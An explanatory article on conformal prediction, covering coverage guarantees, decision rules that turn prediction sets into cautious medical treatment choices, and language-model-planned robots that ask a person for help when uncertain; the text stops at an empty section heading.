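# Turning conformal prediction guarantees into conservative decisions

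## How conformal prediction works and what its guarantee covers

Conformal prediction is a statistical technique that replaces a predictive model's single answer with a set of possible answers. The user chooses an error rate, α, and the technique builds sets that contain the true answer with probability at least 1 − α. For example, a model that classifies skin conditions might output two diagnoses instead of one, and a model that forecasts a quantity would output a range. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) traces the idea to work by Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik in 1998, and its most common version to Papadopoulos and colleagues in 2002. The technique works with any model, including a neural network too complex to analyse, and it needs no assumption about the shape of the data's distribution.

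A system that acts on predictions, some of which will be wrong, needs a rule for how cautious to be. Its designers could add a safety margin by hand, but they would have trouble saying how much protection it gives. They could also rely on the model's reported confidence, but a neural network's probabilities may be overfitted to its training sample. An error rate is more attractive because the user can choose it before seeing any data, it means the same thing for a linear regression as for a large neural network, and anyone can check it afterwards by counting misses. However, it doesn't measure how harmful the misses are, so a set that leaves out the right dose by a milligram counts the same as one that leaves out a fatal allergy. (The section "Limiting missed polyp tissue with conformal risk control" deals with losses other than misses.) The guarantee about misses is also narrower than the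 phrase "90% coverage" suggests.

### Split conformal prediction

Practitioners mostly use a version called split conformal prediction, which splits the data into two parts and has four steps.

1. Train a model on the first part, and use it to define a score s(x, y), a number that is large when the outcome y fits the model's prediction for the input x badly.
2. Compute the score of each of the n labelled examples in the second part, the calibration data, which played no role in the training.
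3. Sort these n scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold. The brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new input x, output the prediction set C(x), which contains every outcome y whose score s(x, y) is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose a model predicts how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure, and the score is the absolute error of the prediction. With n = 99 calibration patients and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest error, because (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.1) = 90. If that error is 4 mmHg and the model predicts a fall of 12 mmHg for a new patient, the prediction set runs from 8 to 16 mmHg.

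The calibration patients must be new to the model because a model usually fits its own training examples too well, so its errors on them are small and a threshold taken from them would be too low. The n + 1 in the third step also keeps the threshold from being too low. With 100 calibration patients, the smallest threshold that covers 90% of them is the 90th score, which gives a coverage of 90/101, or 89.1%, for new patients. Using n + 1 raises the threshold to the 91st score and the coverage to 90.1%.

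With very few calibration examples (eight or fewer at α = 0.1), the position in step three exceeds n, so the threshold is infinite and the set contains every possible outcome. The computer scientist Ben Recht has complained that researchers care too much about guarantees and too little about whether the sets are useful. Jessica Hullman reports one of his examples in *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?* (2024): one can produce sets with 95% coverage from only two data points. He is right, because any level of coverage can be reached by making the sets large enough, so a coverage figure means little without the size of the sets.

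The size of a prediction set depends on the model and the score. Using the absolute error as the score gives every patient an interval of the same width. Dividing that error by an estimate of how much outcomes vary among similar patients gives wider intervals where prediction is hard and narrower ones where it is easy. Conformalized quantile regression starts with the model's estimates of a low and a high quantile and moves both ends outwards or inwards by the same calibrated amount. In classification, a common score is the negative of the probability the model gives to a label, so the set contains every label whose probability is above some cutoff. The coverage guarantee holds for all of these scores.

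### The rank argument

The guarantee relies on exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration examples and the new example would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool, even though those draws depend on one another.

The 99 calibration scores and the score of the new patient's true outcome, which the user does not know, make 100 scores. Because the model was fixed without using data from any of these 100 patients, the scores are exchangeable, as the patients are. If no two scores are equal, the new one is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 100, so it has rank 90 or lower with probability 90%. A rank of 90 or lower means that at most 89 calibration scores lie below the new score, so the new score does not exceed the 90th smallest calibration score. The true outcome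 is in C(x) exactly when this holds, so the coverage is exactly 90%.

For other values of n and α, the same reasoning gives a coverage of ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉/(n + 1), which exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n + 1). Ties between scores can only raise the coverage. The argument doesn't depend on the model's accuracy or the form of the distribution. Even with a very inaccurate model, coverage is still 90%, because the prediction sets are wide enough to make up for the model's errors.

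Exchangeability is easily broken, sometimes by a step that seems harmless. In an exercise from Angelopoulos and colleagues, a user has two trained models and builds the prediction sets with whichever has the lower error on the calibration data. The guarantee no longer applies, because this choice favours a model whose calibration scores happen to be small, and the new patient's score played no part in it. Data that drift over time break the assumption more obviously (see "What happens to the guarantees when the data change"), and Recht points out that a decision based on a prediction can also change the distribution.

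### Three promises under one name

The 90% in the rank argument is an average over both the draw of the calibration data and the draw of the new case. This is called marginal coverage. But a hospital has one calibration sample, which it may use for years, and a patient is interested in one case, so each could reasonably ask for a stronger guarantee.

What matters to the hospital is coverage given its own calibration data, meaning the share of future patients whose outcomes will fall inside their sets now that the threshold is fixed. This share depends on which cases happened to be in the calibration sample. If they were unusually easy, the threshold is too low and stays too low. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the exact distribution of this share for independent draws and continuous scores. With n = 99 and α = 0.1 it is Beta(90, 10), the distribution of the 90th smallest of 99 random numbers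 drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Its mean is 0.90 and its variance is α(1 − α)/(n + 2), so its standard deviation is about 0.03.

About 46% of calibration samples of this size give the hospital a true coverage below 90%, and about 6% give it a true coverage below 85%. With 999 patients instead of 99, the standard deviation of the true coverage drops to just under 0.01. A hospital that cannot collect more data can reduce the risk of low coverage by raising the threshold. If it uses the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th, the chance that its true coverage is below 90% falls to about 2.5%, but the intervals become wider for everybody.

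In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, Vovk (2012) proved an earlier bound that is simpler to use, though he calls it "somewhat crude". With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration sample, the true miss rate is at most α + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). For 99 patients and δ = 0.05, this bound is 22%, while the Beta distribution gives about 15%.

These results require independent draws, not just exchangeability, because exchangeable scores can share a common random influence that does not average out with more data. They also apply only to split conformal prediction. Full conformal prediction, the older version, uses all the data for both training and calibration, and retrains the model for every candidate outcome. It has the same marginal guarantee, but Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a score for which, in nearly a fraction α of data samples, its prediction sets miss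 the true outcome in every future case. The score is contrived, and practical scores may well behave better. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) notes that full conformal prediction regains a guarantee if the training algorithm is assumed to be stable, meaning roughly that small changes in the data change the fitted model little.

Conditional coverage, which the patient would want, means that the sets contain the true outcome 90% of the time for each input or group separately. Marginal coverage does not imply it. If the sets never contain the true outcome for 1% of inputs but contain it 90.9% of the time for the others, the average is 0.99 × 0.909, or about 90%, and the marginal guarantee still holds. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, imagine a doctor whose blood pressure forecasts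 are right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25. They point out that accurate forecasts for other patients do not reassure a patient whose own forecast is wrong.

Coverage is also averaged over sets of different sizes, which users can see. A commenter on Hullman's post warned that people will assume a single-label set is right at least 1 − α of the time, and that this assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose 40% of inputs get sets of several labels, which always include the truth, and the other 60% get a single label, which is right five times in six. Overall coverage is 90%, but the single labels are right only 83% of the time. A system would be most likely to act on these single labels without checking.

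### Why coverage for every input is out of reach

Vovk, and separately Lei and Wasserman, proved that a method guaranteeing 90% coverage for every input must give uninformative sets unless it makes assumptions about the distribution. When inputs vary continuously, so that no exact input recurs, such a method's prediction intervals have infinite expected length. In classification, each label must appear in the set with probability at least 1 − α, so with ten labels and α = 0.1 the average set contains at least nine. A method that uses no data can do as well by outputting all ten labels with probability 0.9 and none otherwise.

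The proof by Angelopoulos and colleagues starts with any input x and any outcome y, however absurd. It then considers a second distribution that matches the real one except that, with a tiny probability ε, an example is exactly the pair (x, y). Under this second distribution, x practically always comes with y, so a method whose guarantee holds for every input and every distribution must include y in C(x) with probability at least 1 − α. But for a sample of n examples, the probability of any event differs by at most nε between the two distributions, and ε can be as small as one likes. The method must therefore also include y with probability at least 1 − α under the real distribution, and this holds for every outcome y.

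The theorem implies that the sets must be huge even for smooth data. A method that guards against a hidden spike at every input has to give huge sets everywhere, including where there is no spike.

Barber and colleagues considered a weaker requirement, that the coverage hold for every subgroup that makes up at least a share δ of the population. A trivial way to meet it is to run ordinary conformal prediction at the level αδ. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1 that means 99.5% coverage overall, which is enough because a group that makes up a tenth of the population can have at most ten times the overall miss rate. The resulting intervals are very wide, and they proved that no method can do much better on expected length. But "every subgroup" includes groups of patients who have nothing in common. If the requirement covered only groups of similar patients, other methods could improve on the trivial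 one, and how much would depend on how rich the collection of groups is.

The other option is to assume that similar inputs have similar distributions of outcomes. Conditional coverage can then hold in the limit as the sample grows, but this gives up two of conformal prediction's main attractions, a guarantee for finite samples and freedom from assumptions about the distribution.

### Calibration by group and by class

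Conditional coverage is much easier to guarantee if the user names a modest number of groups in advance. The user then calibrates each group separately, setting its threshold from that group's scores alone. Examples within a group are still exchangeable with a new example from the same group, so the rank argument gives 1 − α coverage in each group. Hullman answers Recht's complaint about marginal guarantees partly by saying that Recht overlooks this kind of step towards conditional coverage.

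Calibrating each group separately requires more data. If only eight of the 99 calibration patients are under 25, the prediction set for a new patient of that age contains every possible outcome at α = 0.1. With nine, the threshold is finite but equals the largest of the nine errors. Vovk advises keeping at least about 100 examples in a typical group. The user also has to choose the groups without looking at the calibration data, for the same reason that ruled out picking the better of two models.

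Calibration by class works similarly, but the class of a new example is unknown, so the method tries each label in turn. It compares the candidate label's score with the scores of calibration examples whose true label is the same, and keeps the candidate if its score is not too high among them.

Vovk tested this on 4,601 messages, some ordinary email and some spam. For each of eight random splits, he trained a classifier on 2,602 messages, calibrated on 999 and tested on the remaining 1,000, with α = 0.05. With one threshold for all messages, the sets missed the true label for 3.64% of ordinary email and 9.06% of spam on average. With a separate threshold for each class, the averages were 5.10% and 5.15%. The share of messages whose sets contained both labels rose only slightly, from 0.41% to 1.15%.

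The experiment also gives an idea of how much a measured miss rate can vary. With the single threshold, it ranged from 4.1% to 7.7% over the eight splits, partly because of chance in the calibration sample and partly because misses were counted on only 1,000 test messages. The single threshold also missed 6.70% of messages with few dollar signs and 2.86% of those with many. Calibration by class doesn't guarantee a miss rate for either of these groups. A user who cares about both class and number of dollar signs would have to calibrate on combinations of the two. The general form of the method, Mondrian conformal prediction, permits this as long as each combination has enough examples.

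Separate thresholds also allow a different α for each class. Losing a genuine email does more harm than letting spam through, so a mail provider might tolerate a miss rate of 1% for genuine email and 10% for spam. The provider has to choose these rates itself, based on how harmful it judges each error to be.

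## Choosing a medical treatment from a prediction set

Suppose a system must choose one treatment for a patient based on a set of possible diagnoses. Acting on the most likely diagnosis can be a mistake, because some errors do much more harm than others. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, describe a doctor who judges from a photograph that psoriasis is more likely than melanoma. The doctor may still do better to follow up as if it were melanoma, because delaying melanoma treatment would be so harmful.

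Choosing a treatment well requires assigning a loss to every combination of treatment and true condition. Coverage then gives a loose upper bound on the expected loss.

### From coverage to expected harm

For a given patient, let w be the largest loss that the chosen treatment could cause if the true condition is in the prediction set. Let B be the largest loss possible for any treatment and any condition. When the set contains the true condition, the loss is at most w. When it doesn't, which happens with probability at most α, the loss is at most B. If losses are never negative, adding the two cases gives

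expected loss ≤ (average of w) + αB.

The averages run over patients and calibration samples, so marginal coverage is enough, and the bound holds for any way of choosing the treatment.

With w = 1 for every patient, B = 1,000 and α = 0.05, the bound is 1 + 50 = 51, nearly all of it from the misses. The expected loss can nearly reach this bound. With 95% coverage, it is 0.95 + 50 = 50.95 if every covered patient has a loss of 1 and every miss has a loss of 1,000, but it is at most 1 if no miss has a loss above 1.

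Bringing the contribution of the misses down to 1 would require lowering α to 0.001. Split conformal prediction would then need at least 999 calibration patients to give a finite threshold, and its sets would become larger, so w would probably rise. A designer who mainly wants to limit the expected loss can calibrate the loss itself (see "Limiting missed polyp tissue with conformal risk control").

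Coverage is more informative about the cases where the prediction set contains the true outcome. With probability at least 1 − α, the loss is at most w, however large B is. *Fuzzy Prediction Sets* (2025) notes that the worst-case-in-set rule, which chooses the treatment whose worst loss within the set is smallest, gives the tightest limit of this kind.

### Choosing the treatment with the best worst case

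Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, asked what kind of decision-maker should use this rule. Their answer is a risk-averse one, in a particular sense: someone who wants a good result with high probability and gives no weight to how bad the remaining cases are. They work with utilities, where higher is better, but the argument is the same for losses. For each patient x, the decision-maker chooses a treatment and a ceiling c(x) on its loss. The ceilings must satisfy

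Pr[loss ≤ c(X)] ≥ 1 − α,

and the aim is to make them as low as possible on average. For a single patient whose probabilities are known, the lowest ceiling is a quantile of the loss, which corresponds to what people in finance call value at risk.

Suppose the decision-maker has only the prediction sets and knows only that their marginal coverage is at least 1 − α. Kiyani and colleagues proved that, for α below 0.5, no rule can guarantee a better result than the worst-case-in-set rule. In the proof, an adversary sees the rule and then picks any distribution of patients and conditions that meets the coverage requirement. The adversary can make all patients identical and give them all the condition in their set that is worst for the treatment they will get. Coverage is then 100%, so the requirement holds, and no valid ceiling on the loss can be lower than that treatment's worst loss within the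 set. The decision-maker therefore does best by choosing a treatment that makes this worst loss as small as possible. The loss then stays within the ceiling whenever the set contains the true condition, which has probability at least 1 − α under any distribution the adversary picks.

The theorem doesn't show that the worst-case-in-set rule is the only optimal one. The adversary will choose patients with the least favourable set, so a rule could do somewhat worse on other sets and still have the same overall guarantee. But for any one set, no treatment has a lower worst-case loss across the conditions in it than the one the worst-case-in-set rule chooses.

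### Sets designed for the decision

Two methods can have the same coverage but differ greatly in how useful their sets are for choosing a treatment. Cortes-Gomez, Patiño and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Focused Uncertainty Quantification*, give an example from dermatology in which the true disease was squamous cell carcinoma. Standard conformal prediction produced a set of nine diagnoses, some benign and some malignant, that called for completely different treatments. Their method, which has the same coverage guarantee but favours sets of related diseases, produced five diagnoses, all malignant.

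Kiyani and colleagues asked which sets are best for a decision-maker who uses the worst-case-in-set rule. Their main experiment, on chest X-rays, has four conditions and four possible actions. The following table shows their utilities converted to losses.

| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Pneumonia | 10 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
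| COVID-19 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Lung opacity | 9 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Suppose a policy orders more tests for a patient and guarantees a loss of at most 3. The guarantee holds if the patient has pneumonia, COVID-19 or a lung opacity, but fails if the patient is healthy. If those three conditions form the patient's prediction set, the guarantee holds exactly when the set contains the true condition. So if a policy's guarantees hold for 95% of patients, sets built this way have 95% coverage. The worst-case-in-set rule also chooses more tests for this patient, because their loss within the set is at most 3, while the loss can reach 7 with antibiotics or quarantine and 10 with no action.

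The core of the equivalence theorem is that the best policy and the best prediction sets achieve the same average ceiling. Given any policy whose ceilings hold with probability 1 − α, one can build sets with coverage 1 − α for which the worst-case-in-set rule gives ceilings at least as low. Conversely, applying the rule to any sets with that coverage yields a policy with valid ceilings. For this objective, a well-designed set therefore works as well as a full probability distribution.

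The best sets cover some types of patient more often than others. Suppose half of a clinic's patients are probably healthy, with a 90% chance of being normal, 2% of pneumonia, 5% of COVID-19 and 3% of lung opacity. The other half are unclear cases, with a 40% chance of being normal, 30% of pneumonia, 20% of COVID-19 and 10% of lung opacity. If each type must have 95% coverage, the best treatment for both is more tests, with a ceiling of 6. But if only the average must be 95%, the clinic can give the unclear cases 100% coverage and the probably healthy ones 90%. The set for a probably healthy patient then contains only "normal", the treatment is no action, and the ceiling is 0. The average ceiling falls from 6 to 3, but every probably healthy patient who is ill goes home untreated, and these patients are all of the misses.

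Coverage is uneven because the clinic minimises an average ceiling under a marginal guarantee. Kiyani and colleagues say their results can be extended to guarantees for groups named in advance. Such guarantees would stop the clinic from making this trade between its two types of patient.

### Risk-Averse Calibration

In practice the clinic has only a model's estimates of the true probabilities. Risk-Averse Calibration (RAC), an algorithm by Kiyani and colleagues, uses these estimates to design the sets and then calibrates a single control parameter λ (β in their paper). A larger λ puts more weight on coverage and makes the algorithm more cautious.

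1. For a patient and a coverage level t, use the model's probabilities to find the treatment with the lowest loss ceiling that holds with probability t.
2. For a given λ, choose the t that makes the ceiling minus λt as small as possible. The patient's provisional set contains the conditions for which the treatment's loss stays within the ceiling.
3. For a new patient, try each condition y in turn. Pretend that y is the true condition and find the smallest λ at which the provisional sets cover at least a share 1 − α of the n calibration patients and the new patient together.
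4. Keep y in the final set if the new patient's provisional set at that λ contains it.
5. Choose the treatment with the smallest worst loss in the final set, and report that loss as the ceiling.

In the clinic example, any λ between 10 and 60 gives the division described above, with 90% coverage for the probably healthy patients and 100% for the unclear cases.

The guarantee again comes from exchangeability. When the condition tried in step three is the true one, the new patient enters the calculation just as the calibration patients do, and is therefore as likely as any of them to be covered. Coverage is at least 1 − α, so the loss stays within the reported ceiling with at least that probability. A poor model raises the ceilings but doesn't invalidate them.

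RAC differs from standard conformal methods in how its sets change with coverage, as well as in its score. A standard method keeps every condition whose score is below a threshold, so asking for more coverage can only add conditions. The best set for a decision can also lose conditions as coverage rises. For the unclear cases in the clinic, the best set with 40% coverage contains only "normal", and the decision is no action. The best set with 60% coverage contains the three illnesses but not "normal", because ordering more tests then has a ceiling of 3.

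### The chest X-ray experiment

Kiyani and colleagues tested RAC on the COVID-19 Radiography Database, a public collection of chest X-rays in the table's four categories. They used 70% of the images to train an Inception-v3 image classifier, 10% for calibration and 20% for testing.

One baseline, called best response, used the calibration data to adjust the classifier's probabilities and then chose the action with the highest expected utility. The other baselines built sets by split conformal prediction and applied the worst-case-in-set rule. They used three scores: one minus the probability of the condition, the total probability of all more likely conditions, and a score from Cortes-Gomez and colleagues adapted to this rule.

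All the set-based methods met their target coverage. RAC gave the best average guarantee at every α tested, and the highest average utility of the set-based methods. Best response had the highest average utility overall, but it chose no action for more than 60% of the patients who had COVID-19. RAC at α = 0.02 chose no action for fewer than 10% of them, and its average utility was less than 5% below that of best response.

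Best response looks risky in these figures partly because of the loss table. For a patient with COVID-19, the loss from no action is only 8 higher than the loss from ordering tests, while testing a healthy person has a loss of 6. If a patient could only be healthy or have COVID-19, no action would have the lower expected loss whenever the probability of "normal" exceeded 57%. A hospital that considers an untreated infection a critical mistake should assign it a much higher loss, and best response would then avoid it more often.

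The classifier also contributed. With this table, best response chooses no action only when "normal" has more than half the probability, so the adjusted model must have rated over 60% of the COVID-19 patients as probably healthy. A better model would probably have narrowed the gap.

Kiyani and colleagues had ChatGPT design the table as a proof of concept, and they don't claim that it is clinically accurate. They write that any other reasonable table would lead to the same findings. In a hospital, though, the guarantee would be about these numbers, and it would mean little if they were wrong. Kiyani and colleagues leave the effect of a wrong table to future work.

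### Adding a penalty for conditions outside the set

A decision-maker who cares about expected loss can't ignore the misses, because a rare disaster may account for most of the expected harm. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, kept the idea of an adversary but had the adversary maximise the expected loss. For one patient, the adversary must put probability at least 1 − α on the set and can do anything with the rest. The worst choice is to put 1 − α on the most harmful condition inside the set and α on the most harmful one outside, or to put everything inside if nothing outside is worse. The worst-case expected loss of a treatment is therefore

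(worst loss inside) + α × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside),

where the second term counts as zero if it is negative. Their policy is to choose the treatment with the smallest value of this sum. At α = 0 it is the same as the worst-case-in-set rule.

Suppose that, for one patient, "treat" has a worst loss of 10 inside the set and 20 outside, while "wait" has a worst loss of 5 inside and 1,000 outside. Suppose also that α = 0.05 holds for this particular patient. The worst-case-in-set rule leads to "wait" because 5 is less than 10. The penalised rule leads to "treat" because its penalised loss is 10 + 0.05 × 10 = 10.5, compared with 5 + 0.05 × 995 = 54.75 for "wait". Both rules would lead to "wait" only if α were below about 0.5%.

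The two results are compatible because they use different criteria. "Wait" has the lower loss ceiling that holds with 95% probability, even if its worst loss outside the set is a million. Someone who wants a low expected loss has no reason to choose by that ceiling. The penalised rule seems closer to what a hospital would ordinarily mean by "cautious", but it can be too cautious because it assumes that every miss is the most harmful one possible. If the outcome with a loss of 1,000 is only one of many conditions outside the set, its probability may be far below 5%.

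Wang and Dobriban's algorithm, Risk-Optimal Conformal Prediction (ROCP), also designs the sets for the decision. It follows the steps of RAC with two changes.

- In steps one and two, it minimises a weighted sum in place of the ceiling alone: t × (ceiling) + (1 − t) × (the largest loss the treatment can cause for any condition). It picks the treatment with the smallest sum for each t, and then the t that makes this sum minus λt as small as possible. The provisional set still contains the conditions for which the treatment's loss stays within the ceiling.
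- In step five, it applies the penalised rule, with the overall α, in place of the worst-case-in-set rule.

The calibration of λ is otherwise the same, with larger values again more cautious, and the final sets have the same marginal coverage.

Wang and Dobriban also used a second loss table for the clinic, in which every loss for a sick patient is ten times higher, except the losses from ordering more tests. With the original table, taking no action for a probably healthy patient at 90% coverage has a worst-case expected loss of 0.1 × 10 = 1, well below the 6 for more tests. With the new table, that loss becomes 0.1 × 100 = 10, so the best sets and treatments under ROCP's objective switch to more tests. Under RAC's objective, such a patient still goes home, because the ceiling for a set containing only "normal" is 0 with both tables.

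ROCP has a weakness that RAC doesn't share. Wang and Dobriban derived the penalised rule for sets that have coverage 1 − α for each patient separately, but in practice they use it with marginal coverage. Suppose a system used the rule with α = 0.05 for a probably healthy patient whose set contains only "normal". Under the table with higher losses, the worst-case expected loss would be 5 for no action and 6 for more tests, so the system would send the patient home. But the true miss rate for such patients is 10%, so the true expected loss of sending them home is 9.7, which exceeds the calculated limit of 5, against about 5.6 for more tests. Wang and Dobriban prove that ROCP's sets have marginal coverage in finite samples, but they have no such guarantee for its expected loss.

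### The experiment with costlier mistakes

Wang and Dobriban repeated the chest X-ray experiment with the same database, classifier and proportions of training, calibration and test data, and averaged the results over 20 random splits. They compared ROCP with RAC, best response and split conformal sets made with three standard scores. They applied both the worst-case-in-set rule and the penalised rule to each kind of split conformal set. They counted a critical mistake whenever a method chose the most harmful action for the patient's true condition.

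With the original loss table, ROCP and RAC differed little. ROCP had a similar worst-case expected loss and a slightly higher actual average loss, but it made fewer critical mistakes. On the standard sets, the two rules gave nearly identical results. Best response again had the lowest average loss but made many more critical mistakes.

With the higher-loss table, RAC's worst-case expected loss and actual loss both rose sharply at larger values of α. Both losses stayed stable under ROCP, and its actual loss nearly matched that of best response. ROCP also almost eliminated critical mistakes, while RAC made about as many as before. On the standard sets, the penalised rule gave lower losses than the worst-case-in-set rule when α was 0.05 or higher.

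The table helps explain why α matters. Suppose a patient's set contains only COVID-19. The worst-case-in-set rule leads to quarantine, which has zero loss if the set is right. Under the penalised rule, the worst-case expected loss is 70α for quarantine, because its loss is 70 if the patient has pneumonia, and 2 + 4α for more tests. Quarantine is therefore better at α = 0.02 (1.4 versus 2.08), but more tests are better at α = 0.05 (2.2 versus 3.5).

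ROCP's low actual loss is better evidence that it chooses treatments well than its near absence of critical mistakes. Ordering more tests never leads to a loss above 6 in either table, so a system that ordered tests for everyone would make no critical mistakes, but it would have a loss of 6 for every healthy patient.

Wang and Dobriban found a similar pattern in a toy driving problem built from road images, where a collision had a loss of 60 and an unnecessary stop had a loss of 6. ROCP matched or beat every other method on both worst-case and actual loss, and RAC's actual loss began to rise once α exceeded about 0.03. Both problems include an action that is never very harmful, so the penalised rule always has a safe option available. Neither experiment shows how well the rule performs when every available treatment can be disastrous.

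### The probabilities that a set leaves out

A more basic objection to choosing treatments from sets is that, as Hullman and colleagues point out, a prediction set "offers no measure of the credibility of items within the set", whereas a calibrated probability translates directly into a decision. (Probabilities are calibrated if, for example, 30% of the cases given a 30% chance of pneumonia turn out to have it.) They accept that sets suit someone who wants to maximise the worst case, but doubt that this is always what a user needs.

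Two patients have the same set, "normal" and COVID-19, but one is 90% likely to be healthy and the other only 20%. Under the original loss table, the worst-case-in-set rule orders more tests for both. A doctor who knew the probabilities and wanted the lowest expected loss would send the first patient home, for an expected loss of 1 instead of 5.6 with tests, and quarantine the second, for an expected loss of 1.6 instead of 2.8. The penalised rule protects against the worst distribution that the coverage guarantee allows, but it also gives both patients the same treatment.

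Simeone (2026), in the lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, proves a version of the equivalence theorem for a single patient whose probabilities are known. The lowest ceiling on loss that holds with probability 1 − α equals the lowest worst-case loss achievable with any prediction set that has that coverage. A decision-maker who cares only about this ceiling can therefore do as well with the right set as with the full probabilities. Simeone also shows that a risk-neutral decision-maker, who minimises expected loss, needs the full probabilities.

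This reply works only if the set was built with the treatment in mind. In their proof, Kiyani and colleagues choose the treatment first, then form the set from the conditions for which that treatment does well enough. Building such a set requires the loss table and the probabilities, or at least good estimates of them. The theorem therefore gives no assurance to a doctor who receives a standard set built without regard to treatment. It also gives no reason to withhold trustworthy probabilities when they are available, since a system could use them to choose the treatment directly.

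The stronger argument for sets is that the probabilities are often unreliable, as Hullman and colleagues themselves note. Methods that make them reliable for many overlapping groups at once need an impractical amount of data when there are more than a few possible labels. Calibrated probabilities can also be uninformative. Simeone notes that a model that ignores the X-ray and gives every patient the overall frequency of each disease is perfectly calibrated, yet a doctor who relied on it would treat all patients alike. A guarantee based on conformal sets holds at the stated rate even when the probabilities are wrong, though the guarantee may be weak.

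Another disadvantage of sets designed for a decision is that each is made for a single loss table. Two hospitals that weigh an unnecessary quarantine differently therefore need different sets, even for the same patients and model. Calibrated probabilities can serve both hospitals if both want to minimise expected loss. Kiyani and colleagues leave open whether anything comparable exists for risk-averse decision-makers.

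## A robot that asks for help when more than one action remains possible

The rules in the last section always choose a treatment, even when the conditions in the set call for very different ones. A system could instead act only when its prediction set contains a single option, and leave all other decisions to a person. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) applied this rule to robots that take instructions in ordinary language. In one of their examples, a person tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The robot can't tell which bowl the person means, and heating the metal one could start a fire, so it should ask.

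### How the robot decides when to ask

KnowNo, a method by Ren and colleagues, uses a large language model to plan a robot's next action. Its prediction sets contain possible actions, and the "true outcome" is the action the person wants. The method has four steps.

1. The language model reads a description of the scene and the instruction, and writes four different candidate actions. The system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the list.
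2. The system asks the model which option is correct and records the probability that the model gives to each of the five letters.
3. It keeps every option whose probability reaches a calibrated cutoff.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise a person chooses the right action from the set, or stops the robot if the set doesn't contain it.

The method scores letters because the probability of a whole sentence depends heavily on its length. When Ren and colleagues scored whole sentences in simulated tasks with vague quantities ("a few blocks"), the robot asked for help every time, compared with 79% of the time when they scored letters.

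To set the cutoff, they labelled the right action in 400 scenarios, which took about an hour and a half for tasks with a single step. Each example's score is one minus the probability the model gives the right action. They wanted the guarantee to hold for their particular calibration sample with 99% probability, so they used the Beta distribution from the first section to choose a stricter level than the target, about 0.11 for α = 0.15 and 400 examples.

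The guarantee on task success follows from coverage. If the set contains the right action, either the robot carries it out alone or the person picks it. The task therefore fails only when the set leaves out the right action, so the robot succeeds in at least 1 − α of tasks. This assumes that the scene description is complete, the robot can carry out the chosen action, and the person always answers correctly (see "People who decide with the help of prediction sets").

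### Tasks with several steps

Each action changes what the robot sees next, so the steps of a task are not exchangeable. One could still calibrate each step separately and divide the error rate among the steps, allowing 5% per step for a three-step task with α = 0.15. But this is too cautious if the same tasks tend to go wrong at several steps.

Ren and colleagues instead treat a whole task as one calibration example. Its score is one minus the lowest probability that the model gives to the right action at any step. If the right actions in a three-step task get probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, the score is 0.6. When deployed, the robot applies the same cutoff at every step. The lowest probability reaches the cutoff exactly when all of them do, so with probability at least 1 − α the sets contain the right action at every step.

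The calibration examples include only situations that arise after correct actions. The robot stays in such situations as long as its sets contain the right action, because the robot or the person then takes that action. Once a set omits the right action, the task counts as a failure, so later steps can't affect the guarantee.

The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that exchangeability is less plausible in sequential settings. Calibrating on whole tasks handles the dependence between steps, but the tasks themselves must still be exchangeable. That assumption would fail if a household's requests changed over the year.

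### The experiments of 2023

Ren and colleagues mainly used PaLM-2L, a Google language model now several generations old, so their success and help rates are a poor guide to what a current robot would achieve. In simulation, a robot arm moved blocks and bowls following instructions that were vague about the object, the number or the position. With α = 0.15 and 200 trials per setting, KnowNo came closest overall to the target success rate of 85%. It asked for help in 18% of tasks with vague object names, 69% with vague positions and 79% with vague numbers.

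Ren and colleagues also tested two real robots. One sorted three toy food items according to a person's partly stated preferences, with α = 0.25, and the other fetched, stored and threw away objects in an office kitchen, with α = 0.15. They mainly compared their method with Simple Set, which adds options from most to least probable until their total probability reaches a chosen level. They tuned that level in simulation so that both methods would choose the right plan equally often.

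| Task | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Tasks with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting food | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting food | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

Asking for help greatly increased the success rate, and KnowNo needed less help than Simple Set. The kitchen robot, however, completed only 76% of its tasks, below the target of 85%. Its plans met the target, but its physical actions succeeded only about 86% of the time, and the guarantee assumes that they never fail.

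Ren and colleagues also tried the kitchen tasks with GPT-3.5, which was biased toward the letters D and E whatever options they stood for. The plans were still right 87% of the time, but the rate of requests for help rose to 86%.

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, dropped the assumption that the robot can carry out any plan. Their system generates several possible movements, predicts the result of each, and uses a vision-language model to identify which result fits the instruction. The options include "none of the above". If only that option remains, the robot asks a person to correct its movements and learns from the correction. If several options remain, it asks what the person meant. Yuan and colleagues report a 30% improvement in ambiguous scenarios over methods that do not calibrate the vision-language model. They guarantee that the robot picks the right response,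 whether acting, asking or learning, in at least 1 − α of scenarios.

### Errors when the robot acts alone

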